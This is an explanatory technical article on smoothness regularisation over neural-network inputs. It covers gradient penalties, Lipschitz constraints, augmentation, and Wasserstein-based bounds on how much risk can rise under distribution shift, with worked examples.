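# Smoothness regularisation over the input space: gradient penalties, Lipschitz constraints and augmentation under distribution shift

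## What input smoothness means and why it matters away from the training data

Smoothness regularisation over the input space is a group of methods for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels of a limited set of examples, and the training loss measures the remaining disagreement. Smoothness regularisation adds the requirement that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output or the loss.

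Researchers use smoothness regularisation to stabilise the training of image generators and to defend classifiers against deliberately altered inputs. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) reviews these and other uses. Researchers also use it to cope with distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the network receives in use. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or fog may settle on a camera, and the network then receives inputs unlike its training examples. If the network's output changes slowly with its input, good behaviour on the training data should carry over at least to nearby inputs.

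### Many functions fit the same points

Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the correct output equals the input. The straight line f(x) = x and the wavy function g(x) = x + 2 sin²(πx) both have zero training loss, because the sine term vanishes at every whole number. At x = 0.5, however, the line gives 0.5 and the wavy function gives 2.5. Fresh test data from the same source would not reveal this difference if every input lies within 0.02 of a whole number, because the two functions never differ by more than 0.01 there.

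Large networks have the same problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They retrained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Held-out performance stayed the same, but performance outside the training distribution varied between runs. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) formalises this by defining the set of all functions that are near-optimal on a distribution, and notes that predictions on samples from that distribution cannot distinguish between these functions.

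How bad this is depends on the data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, provides several training domains per dataset and a shifted validation set for choosing between models. Across its datasets, excluding two with small test groups, the standard deviation of performance averaged 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on unshifted data, a small difference. More varied training data may already rule out many of the bad fits.

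Smoothness regularisation is a way to choose among the remaining fits by favouring the one that changes slowly. Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, appeal to Occam's razor for a related preference, against needless non-linearity. Preferring smoothness is still an assumption about the world, and it would wrongly favour the line over the wavy function if the true relation oscillates between the whole numbers.

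A preference for smoothness also doesn't help much when the wrong function fits the training data better than the right one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. Using the ink improves accuracy on the training distribution, so classifiers that use it and classifiers that ignore it don't fit equally well, which is the case where a preference for smoothness would decide between them. A very smooth classifier can still use the ink.

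### Gradient, Jacobian and Lipschitz constant

Here x is the input, f(x) is the vector of outputs, y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss. The input gradient is the derivative of the loss, ∇ₓℓ(f(x), y), or of one output, ∇ₓfₖ(x), with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. (Ordinary training uses the derivative with respect to the weights.) The length of the input gradient is the rate at which the loss or output changes in the steepest direction at x. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs, with ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ in row i and column j.

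To reduce a matrix A to one number, one can take its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector:

‖A‖₂ = max ‖Av‖ / ‖v‖ over all v ≠ 0.

The spectral norm of the Jacobian is thus the fastest rate at which the whole output can move as the input leaves x. The Lipschitz constant extends this from one point to all pairs of points. It is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

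*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives the standard result that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function with one output on a convex domain equals the supremum of the gradient's length over that domain. With several outputs, the Jacobian's spectral norm replaces the gradient's length. In the example above, the line has Lipschitz constant 1. The wavy function has slope 1 + 2π sin(2πx), so its Lipschitz constant is 1 + 2π, or about 7.3.

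Computing a real network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so people often work with a Lipschitz bound, a number provably at least as large. The bound that takes the least computation is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, which is valid if the activation functions never stretch distances. This product can be much larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the spectral norms is 100.

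All of these quantities depend on how we measure distance. The usual choice is Euclidean distance between raw inputs, but Rosca and colleagues point out that this is a poor measure of how similar two natural images are. Moving an object a few pixels to the side can change thousands of pixel values without changing the label.

It also matters whether one smooths the loss or the output. By the chain rule, the input gradient of the loss is the transposed Jacobian of the output times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For squared error and a single output, this is 2(f(x) − y) f′(x), which is zero at any perfectly fitted point, however steep the function is there. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the derivative with respect to the output scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the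 right label. The loss gradient can therefore be small at the training points even where the output is steep. With cross-entropy, a smooth output guarantees a smooth loss, because if the scores have Lipschitz constant L, the loss for a fixed label has a constant of at most √2 L.

Input smoothness is different from flatness of the loss with respect to the weights. A toy experiment in *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) found that equal smoothness in the inputs does not imply equal smoothness in the weights. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) derives input smoothness from flatness, but only after removing the weight changes that leave the function unchanged.

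### Near the data or everywhere

The Lipschitz constant above is global because it covers every pair of inputs, whereas a local Lipschitz constant covers only a neighbourhood. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) defines the local constant for a chosen input x₀ and a set of inputs 𝒳 as the smallest L with ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x₀‖ for every x in 𝒳. For the wavy function around x₀ = 0, with 𝒳 extending 0.02 to either side, the local constant is about 1.4, compared with 7.3 globally. Someone who looked only near the training points would think the function was almost as smooth as the line.

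*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses "effective Lipschitz constant" to mean the Lipschitz constant on and around the data distribution. This is the relevant constant as long as new inputs resemble the training data. Under distribution shift they may not, and then smoothness near the training points guarantees little.

Global smoothness restricts the function even in regions where no input will ever fall, and natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Rosca and colleagues warn that this can use up capacity the network needs for its task. In the extreme case, a constant function is perfectly smooth but useless, because it gives the same output for every input.

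### Three families of methods

A gradient penalty adds to the training loss a term that grows with the size of the input gradient or the Jacobian, for example λ‖∇ₓf(x)‖² averaged over sampled points, where λ sets the strength. The penalty acts at those points and, indirectly, around them, so the choice of points matters. The line and the wavy function both have slope 1 at every whole number, so a penalty sampled only at the training inputs is the same for both. Sampling at x = 0.25, where the wavy function is steepest, would give them different penalties.

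Lipschitz constraints change the network itself. A common method divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm so that no layer can stretch distances. The limit holds across the whole input space, including where there is no data. A limit of 2 would exclude the wavy function, while a limit of 0.5 would also exclude the line and leave no function that could fit the four points. Rosca and colleagues saw this kind of underfitting with a limit of 1 on two moons, a toy dataset.

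Augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the inputs, for instance with added noise or shifted crops, usually under the original labels. Adversarial training is a demanding version that searches within a fixed radius of each input for the perturbation that approximately maximises the loss, and trains on that. Augmentation affects the function where the altered copies fall and in the directions of the alterations, but it sets no explicit limit on the slope. In the example, moving each training input by 0.25 to the left or right and keeping its label gives the line a mean squared error of about 0.06 and the wavy function about 1.06, so training now favours the line. But a function that fits the moved points perfectly must climb by 1 over each remaining gap of 0.5. Its slope there averages 2, twice that of the line, so making a function flatter near the data can make it steeper between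 the data points.

### Four goals, judged separately

"Robustness" covers several goals. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shifts, which change the input but leave the label valid, from semantic shifts, which introduce classes absent from the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means still classifying inputs correctly under a covariate shift. Under a semantic shift, none of the network's classes is correct, so the useful response is to flag the input as unfamiliar, which is OOD detection.

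Researchers test two forms of OOD generalisation separately. One is accuracy on common corruptions, which are standard types of synthetic image damage such as noise, blur and compression. The other is accuracy in a new domain, such as another hospital or country, where many properties of the input change together and no formula describes the change.

Certified stability is narrower than any of these. Let m(x) be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Luo and colleagues prove that no perturbation of Euclidean length below m(x) / (√2 L) can change the predicted label. With a margin of 3 and L = 10 the radius is 0.21. The guarantee covers every perturbation of that size, including the worst one, but it concerns only whether the prediction stays the same, and an incorrect prediction can be just as stable. (A Lipschitz constant also gives a bound on the average loss under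 a shift, if one knows how far the distribution has moved.)

Success at one of these goals does not imply success at another, and achieving one can lower clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered test data from the training distribution. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to five medical image datasets. On one set of tissue images, clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, while accuracy on corrupted images rose from 24.9% to 45.8%. Accuracy on corrupted images improved on four of the five datasets. They did not test images from independent sources.

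That omission matters because gains on synthetic shifts often fail to carry over to natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared models by effective robustness, meaning accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts. Across eight comparisons between synthetic and natural shifts, the correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.61. Two exceeded 0.5, so the two kinds of robustness are sometimes related, but not reliably. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) likewise found that adversarial robustness was informative about artificial corruptions but not about natural shifts.

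Adversarial training can make a classifier perform worse on a new domain. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of classifiers that can use either a feature that determines the label or a spurious one that merely accompanies the label in most training examples. Training on perturbed data can make the classifier rely more or less on the spurious feature, depending on how easily each feature separates the classes and how strong the spurious correlation is. The analysis covers linear classifiers on simulated features, so it shows that both outcomes are possible but not how common each is in deep networks.

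Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 out-of-distribution detection methods on 56 networks that shared one architecture and one training set but were trained differently. Detection improved with clean accuracy up to the level of the standard network, then declined slightly among networks with more advanced training, including some with heavy augmentation. Li and colleagues give a reason why a good classifier may be a poor detector. They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, a task that did not require it to learn what separates a dog from a cat. When they then showed it dogs, a common detection method that measures distance in the network's internal features scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

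## What a smoothness bound guarantees under a distribution shift

If the loss changes slowly with the input, its average cannot rise much when the inputs move only a little. A formal guarantee needs a measure of how far the whole distribution has moved, usually the Wasserstein distance W₁(P, Q). This is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn the training distribution P into the test distribution Q.

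### Pairing training inputs with test inputs

The proof uses a coupling of P and Q, which is a joint distribution over pairs (x, x′) in which x follows P and x′ follows Q. W₁(P, Q) is the smallest average of ‖x − x′‖ over all couplings.

Let h(x) be the expected loss at input x, and suppose that h has Lipschitz constant L. Then every pair satisfies

h(x′) − h(x) ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖.

Now average both sides over the pairs. The left side becomes the risk on Q minus the risk on P, where risk means the average loss over a distribution, and this difference is the same for every coupling. The right side becomes L times the average distance, which is smallest for the best coupling. Therefore

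risk on Q ≤ risk on P + L · W₁(P, Q).

Swapping P and Q gives the same limit on a fall in risk. No tighter bound is possible from L and W₁ alone. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, W₁ equals the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. So for any two distributions, some loss with Lipschitz constant L produces a change in risk arbitrarily close to the limit.

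### When the correct answer changes as well

The function h depends on the correct labels as well as the network, so a smooth network does not guarantee that h is smooth. This is not a problem for image damage, because each clean image can be paired with its damaged copy, which has the same label y. The risk then rises by at most the maximum slope of ℓ(f(x), y) for fixed y, times the average distance between an image and its copy.

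New photographs come with their own labels. Let g be the true labelling function, and measure the error by the distance |f(x) − g(x)|. For a training input x and a test input x′, the triangle inequality gives

|f(x′) − g(x′)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(x′)|.

The first term on the right is at most the Lipschitz constant of f times the distance between the inputs, and the last is at most the constant of g times the same distance. Averaging over the best coupling gives

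error on Q ≤ error on P + (L_f + L_g) · W₁(P, Q).

*Learning Where to Learn* (Guerra, Nelsen and Yang, 2025) proves this in a general form that also covers inputs and outputs with infinitely many dimensions.

The earlier example shows the effect of the extra term. Suppose the true relation is the wavy function, with L_g of about 7.3, and the network has learned the line, with L_f = 1. The two agree at the training inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. If every test input lies 0.5 to the right of a training input, the bound on the error is 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.1, and the actual error is 2. Smoothing the network to the constant 1.5 lowers L_f + L_g only from 8.3 to 7.3, but raises the training error from 0 to 1. The bound rises to about 4.6 and the actual error to 2.5.

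The guarantee can be weaker for classification, because the correct label jumps where one class meets another. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the classes are at least a distance d apart, the slope of g between data points is at most 1/d. As the gap shrinks to zero, L_g grows without limit, and smoothing f cannot offset that growth.

Leaving g out can produce a false guarantee. In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) study how risk changes when a model trained on newer data replaces a deployed one. They bound the effect of the shift by W₁ times the slope of the loss for a fixed label. They assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, but this is not enough to make the bound hold. For example, if a classifier gives every image a 0.9 probability of showing a cat, its loss for a fixed label has zero slope, so the bound allows no change in risk. But its cross-entropy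 loss is 0.11 on cats and at least 2.3 on dogs, so the risk rises when dogs become more common.

The labelling itself may also shift, for instance when two hospitals use different thresholds for the same diagnosis. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, give this a separate term:

error on Q ≤ error on P + L_f · a · (covariate shift) + b · (concept shift).

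Here a and b are the slopes of the loss with respect to the prediction and the label. The covariate shift is essentially the Wasserstein distance between the training and test inputs. The concept shift is the average difference between the labels of paired training and test inputs. Smoothing the network reduces L_f but does not change the concept term. If both hospitals see the same scans, the covariate term is already zero, so smoothing cannot reduce it further.

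Earlier definitions of concept shift compare the two labelling rules at the same input. Chen and Xia point out that this fails when test inputs fall where there are no training inputs, because the training distribution does not determine labels there. Comparing labels across pairs avoids the problem but changes what concept shift means. If the labelling rule g stays the same, the concept shift is still positive whenever g differs between the two members of a pair, and for absolute error it is at most L_g · W₁, which recovers the bound of Guerra and colleagues.

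### How far noise moves an image

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each number moves the image by about σ√3072 ≈ 5.5 in Euclidean distance. The length varies little from one noise sample to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. To guarantee that the average loss rises by no more than 0.5, one therefore needs

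L ≤ 0.5 / 5.5 ≈ 0.09.

This is a strict requirement. Suppose two training images with different labels are 10 apart. With L = 0.09, the loss for the first image's label can differ by at most 0.9 between them. If the network gives each image its correct label with probability p, the loss for the first label is −ln p on the first image and at least −ln(1 − p) on the second. So ln(p / (1 − p)) can be at most 0.9, and p at most 0.71. One image can therefore have a loss below 0.34 only if the other has a loss above 0.34.

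Even a bound that limits the rise in loss to 0.5 guarantees little about accuracy. When a classifier picks the wrong label, it gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Under this bound, a network with a clean loss of 0.2 could reach an average loss of 0.7, which is high enough for every prediction to be wrong.

The bound becomes uninformative as the Lipschitz constant L grows. In a ten-class problem, a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3, and once L exceeds about 0.42, the bound allows the loss to rise by more than that. If a designer limits the output scores to a Lipschitz constant of 1, the cross-entropy loss can have a constant of up to √2, and the bound then allows a rise of 7.8. For most networks, only a computed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is available, and it is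 often far above the true value, which weakens the guarantee further.

The loss can rise much less than the bound allows. The bound has to cover a step of length 5.5 in the steepest direction, but the component of random noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.1. Where the loss is roughly linear with a gradient of length G, noise typically changes it by about 0.1 G, whereas a worst-case step of the same length changes it by 5.5 G. Both shifts have the same Wasserstein distance and therefore the same bound, so a network can cope well with noise even when its bound is too loose to be useful.

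### The worst distribution within a given distance

In practice nobody knows the test distribution in advance. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) therefore picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk over a chosen set of distributions. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. DRO connects to smoothness when the set is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data. A ball of order 1 limits the average distance that probability mass moves, order 2 limits the root-mean-square distance, and order ∞ limits the largest distance.

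For order 1, the coupling argument immediately gives

worst-case risk ≤ training loss + ρL.

*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) shows that this is an equality if the input space is unbounded and the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate arbitrarily far away. The worst distribution can then use its whole budget on a few points, moving a fraction ε of the mass by a distance ρ/ε. This raises the average loss by about ε · L · ρ/ε = Lρ, however small ε is. Pixel values have a limited range, so for images the expression is in general only an upper bound.

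For order 2, spreading the movement over many points pays. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at training point i, and δᵢ the step by which that point moves. For small steps, the average loss rises by roughly the average of gᵢ · δᵢ, while the average of ‖δᵢ‖² may not exceed ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest possible rise comes from moving each point along its gradient by an amount proportional to the gradient's length. This gives

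worst-case risk ≈ training loss + ρ · √(average of ‖gᵢ‖²).

The last term is a gradient penalty whose strength is set by ρ, the size of the allowed shift. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) prove that, for sufficiently smooth losses, the error of this approximation vanishes faster than ρ as ρ goes to zero. They also treat other orders, including order ∞, where each point may move by up to ρ, as in adversarial training, and the penalty is ρ times the average gradient length.

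Many training methods penalise the average squared gradient length, rather than its square root, with a fixed weight λ. The two penalties have the same derivative with respect to the model's parameters when the radius ρ equals 2λ times the root-mean-square gradient length. A fixed λ therefore corresponds to a radius that shrinks as training flattens the loss.

Gao's result requires the gradient itself to have a Lipschitz constant, ħ, and bounds the error of the approximation by ħρ². The gradient of a ReLU network jumps where an activation switches between its two linear pieces, so in general no finite ħ exists. Even for smooth networks, the error can be large when ρ is large. At ρ = 5.5, a root-mean-square gradient of 0.09 predicts a rise of 0.5, but the error can be as large as 31ħ. This bound is smaller than the predicted rise only if ħ is below about 0.016.

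With squared error, the approximation can predict zero loss even when the worst-case loss is large. The loss gradient is zero wherever the fit is perfect, so the formula predicts a worst-case loss of zero at any radius for both the line and the wavy function. But moving every input 0.25 to the right while keeping its label, which stays within a radius of 0.25, gives the wavy function a loss of 1.56 and the line a loss of 0.06.

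One can avoid the approximation by rewriting the worst case exactly, under mild conditions, as

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρᵖ + average over i of max over z of [h(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖ᵖ] },

where p is the order, zᵢ are the training points and λ now acts as a price on movement. This replaces a search over distributions with a separate search around each training point. That search is still hard in general, as Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026) note in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*. They replace the maximum with a smooth average over random perturbations. A gradient penalty needs only the slope at the training point, which is much cheaper to obtain.

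### Labels and sample size in the robust problem

Whether a gradient penalty protects against label changes depends on how the distance that defines the ball weights them. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) defines the distance between two labelled examples as the distance between the inputs plus κ times the distance between the labels. If κ is large enough, changing a label adds too much distance to be part of the worst case, and the robust problem for a linear classifier with a suitable loss reduces to the training loss plus a Lipschitz penalty. If κ is small, the worst-case distribution can also include changed labels, and the penalty alone no longer accounts for the worst case.

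Linear regression with absolute error shows the limit of smoothing. Gao and colleagues let both inputs and labels shift, weighting the two equally, and find that the worst-case risk is exactly the training loss plus ρ · max(‖β‖, 1), where β is the vector of weights. The norm of β is the slope of the model, and the 1 is the slope of the loss with respect to the label. Shrinking the weights reduces the worst-case penalty until their norm reaches 1. Below that, the worst distribution shifts the labels instead of the inputs, so flattening the model further doesn't reduce the penalty.

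For deep networks, Cranko and colleagues bound the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ by the training loss plus ρ times the product of the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the layers. They also prove that the adversarial risk, in which each input moves by up to ρ in the worst direction, never exceeds this worst-case risk. Any upper bound on the risk over the ball therefore also bounds the adversarial risk.

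Much of the theory of DRO concerns sampling error, which requires a far smaller radius than a real shift does. For the ball around n training examples to contain the true training distribution, its radius can shrink no faster than about n^(−1/d) in d > 2 dimensions. But Gao proves that, under suitable conditions, a radius of order 1/√n is enough to bound the true risk, up to a remainder of order 1/n. For CIFAR's 50,000 training images, 1/√n is about 0.0045, ignoring constants and logarithms. The noise shift above has a size of 5.5, and collecting more clean images does not reduce it. A radius that works well for ordinary generalisation therefore offers no guarantee against such a shift.

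*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) treats sampling and shift together, and compares two robust methods with ordinary training. Its results assume that the input space and the loss are bounded, and that a single Lipschitz constant L holds for every model training could choose. L must therefore be large enough for the steepest of these models, even if training ends with a much smoother one.

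### Learned operators and repeated predictions

Guerra and colleagues developed their bound for learned operators, which are networks that map one function to another. In one application, the network receives patterns of voltage applied to the surface of a body and the resulting currents, and outputs the unknown conductivity inside the body. The experimenter can choose which voltage patterns to train on, and so partly controls the Wasserstein term. Guerra and colleagues therefore choose training distributions that reduce either the error on the expected test distributions or an upper bound on it. In their experiments, this gave better accuracy under shift than ordinary training on a fixed distribution. They acknowledge that the bound holds for any Lipschitz model, trained or not. Predicting how well a trained network will do would also require estimates of its slope and its error on the training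 distribution.

A simulator that feeds its own predictions back as inputs creates a distribution shift by itself. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and stretches the existing error by a factor of at most L. After n steps the error is at most

ε (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1).

*Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) uses this to bound the Wasserstein distance between simulated and true states of an oil reservoir. With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is about 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 (where the formula becomes nε) and 11.6 for L = 1.1. A small difference in L therefore changes the bound considerably over a long simulation. For L > 1 the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the actual error may grow more slowly.

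### Estimating the bound from data

Applying any of these bounds to a real problem requires estimates of both the shift and the slope. In high dimensions, two samples from the same distribution lie far apart, so the distance between samples is much larger than the distance between the distributions they come from. Chen and Xia note that this bias falls only at the rate N^(−1/d) for N samples in d dimensions. At d = 3,072 and N = 50,000 that factor is still 0.996, though real images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. They correct for the bias by splitting each sample in half, measuring the distances within each distribution as well as between the two, and subtracting the squared within-distribution distances from the squared between-distribution distances. In a 70-dimensional test with Gaussian data, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance.

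They then applied their bound to a competition on predicting the stability of mutated enzymes, with about 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. They trained on 60 families and tested on the other 120. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual errors. Concept shift between the families accounted for most of the failure, so a smoother model would have helped little. On PACS, a set of images in several artistic styles, the bound was looser but still followed the test error during training.

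For the image tasks, Chen and Xia measured the shift in the network's internal features and used only the Lipschitz constant of the last, linear layer. This makes the calculation practical, but the early layers still affect the result through the features. If those layers map cats and dogs to almost the same features, the covariate shift looks small, while the concept shift grows because paired examples have different labels.

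Anjidani and colleagues also measure distance between features, because they consider transport between raw pixels often unstable and semantically meaningless. For the slope, they take a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, of the length of the input gradient on held-out data. Their bound requires this number to be at least the true Lipschitz constant. A quantile at sampled points cannot exceed the maximum over all inputs, so the condition is met only when the two are equal. The resulting score can still be useful for ranking. In their vision experiments, it correlated strongly with the actual loss of performance and identified harmful model updates well.

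### Replacing the single constant

A Lipschitz bound on the rise in loss grows linearly with distance, even if the real loss levels off. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces it with a concave bound. Let Δ(t) be the largest rise in loss within distance t of any training point, and let C be the smallest concave function that is never below Δ. When a training point is paired with a shifted point at distance t, the loss rises by at most C(t). Because C is concave, the average of C(t) over all pairs is at most C evaluated at the average distance, so the worst-case rise in average loss within an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ρ is at most C(ρ). If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, then C(ρ) ≤ Lρ, so the concave bound is at least as tight as the Lipschitz bound. It can also be finite for losses that have no Lipschitz constant, such as the square root of the error.

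For a regression model with slope 1 and a loss equal to half the squared error, capped at 0.5, the Lipschitz bound on the rise in loss at radius ρ is ρ. Chu's formula gives ρ − ρ²/2 up to ρ = 1 and 0.5 beyond that. At a radius of 0.5, the two bounds are 0.5 and 0.375. At 5.5, they are 5.5 and 0.5, but the cap already prevents the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Chu's formula is therefore most useful at moderate radii, before its bound reaches 0.5.

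Computing Δ exactly is intractable for most networks, so Chu derives a curve for each type of layer and composes them. For normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a roughly fixed length, the curve gives a much tighter bound than the Lipschitz constant. With 100 coordinates and a stabilising constant of 0.00001, such a layer has a Lipschitz constant of 316, because it can magnify tiny differences between vectors close to zero. For two inputs a distance of 1 apart, the curve limits the change in output to 20. The curves for sigmoid and attention layers level off in a similar way. For linear layers, ReLU activations and the cross-entropy loss, the curve is just the straight line given by the Lipschitz constant, so for a plain ReLU classifier trained with cross-entropy, the layer-by-layer calculation yields the product of Lipschitz constants.

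## Gradient penalties: what to penalise, where, and how to compute it

Double backpropagation is probably the earliest gradient penalty for neural networks. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, argued that small changes in an input should not change the output, and added a term to the training loss to enforce this. The name refers to running backpropagation, the usual way to compute a network's derivatives, twice in each training step. Hardware was slow at the time, and Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Disciminative Models*, note that the original tests covered only networks with two hidden layers.

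### Penalising the loss or the output

Double backpropagation penalises the input gradient of the loss, so the total for one training example is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(f(x), y)‖².

A Jacobian penalty uses the output scores instead. It adds

λ‖J(x)‖²_F = λ · (sum of all (∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ)²),

where F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so a small value also limits the fastest rate at which the output can move. For a network with a single linear layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, and the penalty is the same as ordinary weight decay.

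A two-sided penalty pulls the length of an output's gradient towards a target K:

λ(‖∇ₓfₖ(x)‖ − K)².

The two-sided penalty is best known from Wasserstein GANs, which are image generators trained with a second network that estimates the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. The estimate relies on the duality described earlier, and the optimal function has slope 1 along the lines that join paired points, so K is 1. DUQ, a classifier that flags unfamiliar inputs, also uses a two-sided penalty to stay sensitive to changes in the input.

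The choice between penalising the gradient of the loss and that of the output matters most when a network is confident. For example, a linear classifier with score f(x) = w · x, where w = (3, 4), and labels y = ±1 has margin m = y f(x) and logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)). The output gradient has length 5 everywhere, but the loss gradient has length 5 / (1 + e^m), which is about 0.60 at a margin of 2 and about 0.0002 at a margin of 10.

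A network can therefore lower a loss-gradient penalty by becoming more confident. Multiplying w by 5 raises an example's margin from 2 to 10. The loss gradient falls from 0.60 to 0.001, while the output gradient rises from 5 to 25. The decision boundary stays 0.4 away from the example, so the same perturbation still changes the prediction.

Penalising the output gradient has the opposite weakness. Dividing w by 10 lowers the penalty by cutting the output gradient to 0.5, but it also cuts the margin to 0.2, so the boundary is still 0.4 away. The ordinary training loss discourages this scaling because it rises as the margin shrinks.

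Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, give a condition that covers both cases. Suppose the classifier is always right when its loss is below ℓ₀. Then no perturbation of length up to ε can cause an error if

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖ + ω(ε) < ℓ₀,

where ω(ε) is the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within a distance ε. With w = (15, 20), the loss and its gradient are both tiny at the example, but the loss reaches 0.69 at the boundary, 0.4 away. Almost all of that rise belongs to ω. With w = (0.3, 0.4), the gradient is small, but the loss is already 0.60 and has little room to rise before it reaches 0.69.

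Real networks can also have tiny loss gradients at vulnerable inputs. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) examined a standard ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. An attack that follows the loss gradient failed on 0.25% of the test images. On those images, the absolute values of the gradient's entries summed to 0.03 on average, compared with about 3,000 where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, made the network misclassify every image.

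Neither penalty is always better. Varga and colleagues compared them on small training sets with 200 images per class and no augmentation. On MNIST, accuracy was 97.4% without a penalty, 97.8% with an output penalty and 97.9% with a loss-gradient penalty. In the same order, the figures were 55.6%, 59.2% and 57.5% on CIFAR-10, and 49.6%, 52.5% and 48.7% on CIFAR-100. They also point out that penalties computed from probabilities or the loss shrink as training converges, so their strength needs careful tuning.

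### The second backward pass

Training requires the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights θ. Writing g for the input gradient ∇ₓℓ, the derivative of ‖g‖² is 2(∂g/∂θ)ᵀg. It contains second derivatives of the loss, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. Double backpropagation computes the product without storing the huge matrix ∂g/∂θ:

1. Run the network forward and compute the loss.
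2. Run backward to the input to obtain g, recording the operations of this pass.
3. Add λ‖g‖² to the loss, and run backward through everything recorded to obtain the derivative with respect to θ.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count this as five passes through the network per batch, compared with two for normal training. In their measurements, training took 2.5 times as long.

With ReLU activations, part of the derivative disappears. Take a single unit, f(x) = a · ReLU(wx + b). Its slope is aw where the unit is active and zero elsewhere. A penalty on the slope can shrink a and w, but its derivative with respect to b is zero almost everywhere, even though b determines where the steep part begins. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the same result for deeper ReLU networks, in which a penalty on the output gradient provides no training signal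 for any of the biases. (A loss-gradient penalty does still affect the biases, through the predicted probabilities.)

### Estimating the Jacobian from one random direction

Backpropagation gives the gradient of one number at a time. Computing the full Jacobian of a classifier with C classes therefore takes C backward passes, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid this with a random projection. They draw a random vector v of length 1 in the C-dimensional output space, and compute the gradient of the single number v · f(x), which is vᵀJ. Then

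‖J‖²_F = C · E[‖vᵀJ‖²],

where E is the average over random directions. This holds because the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix divided by C.

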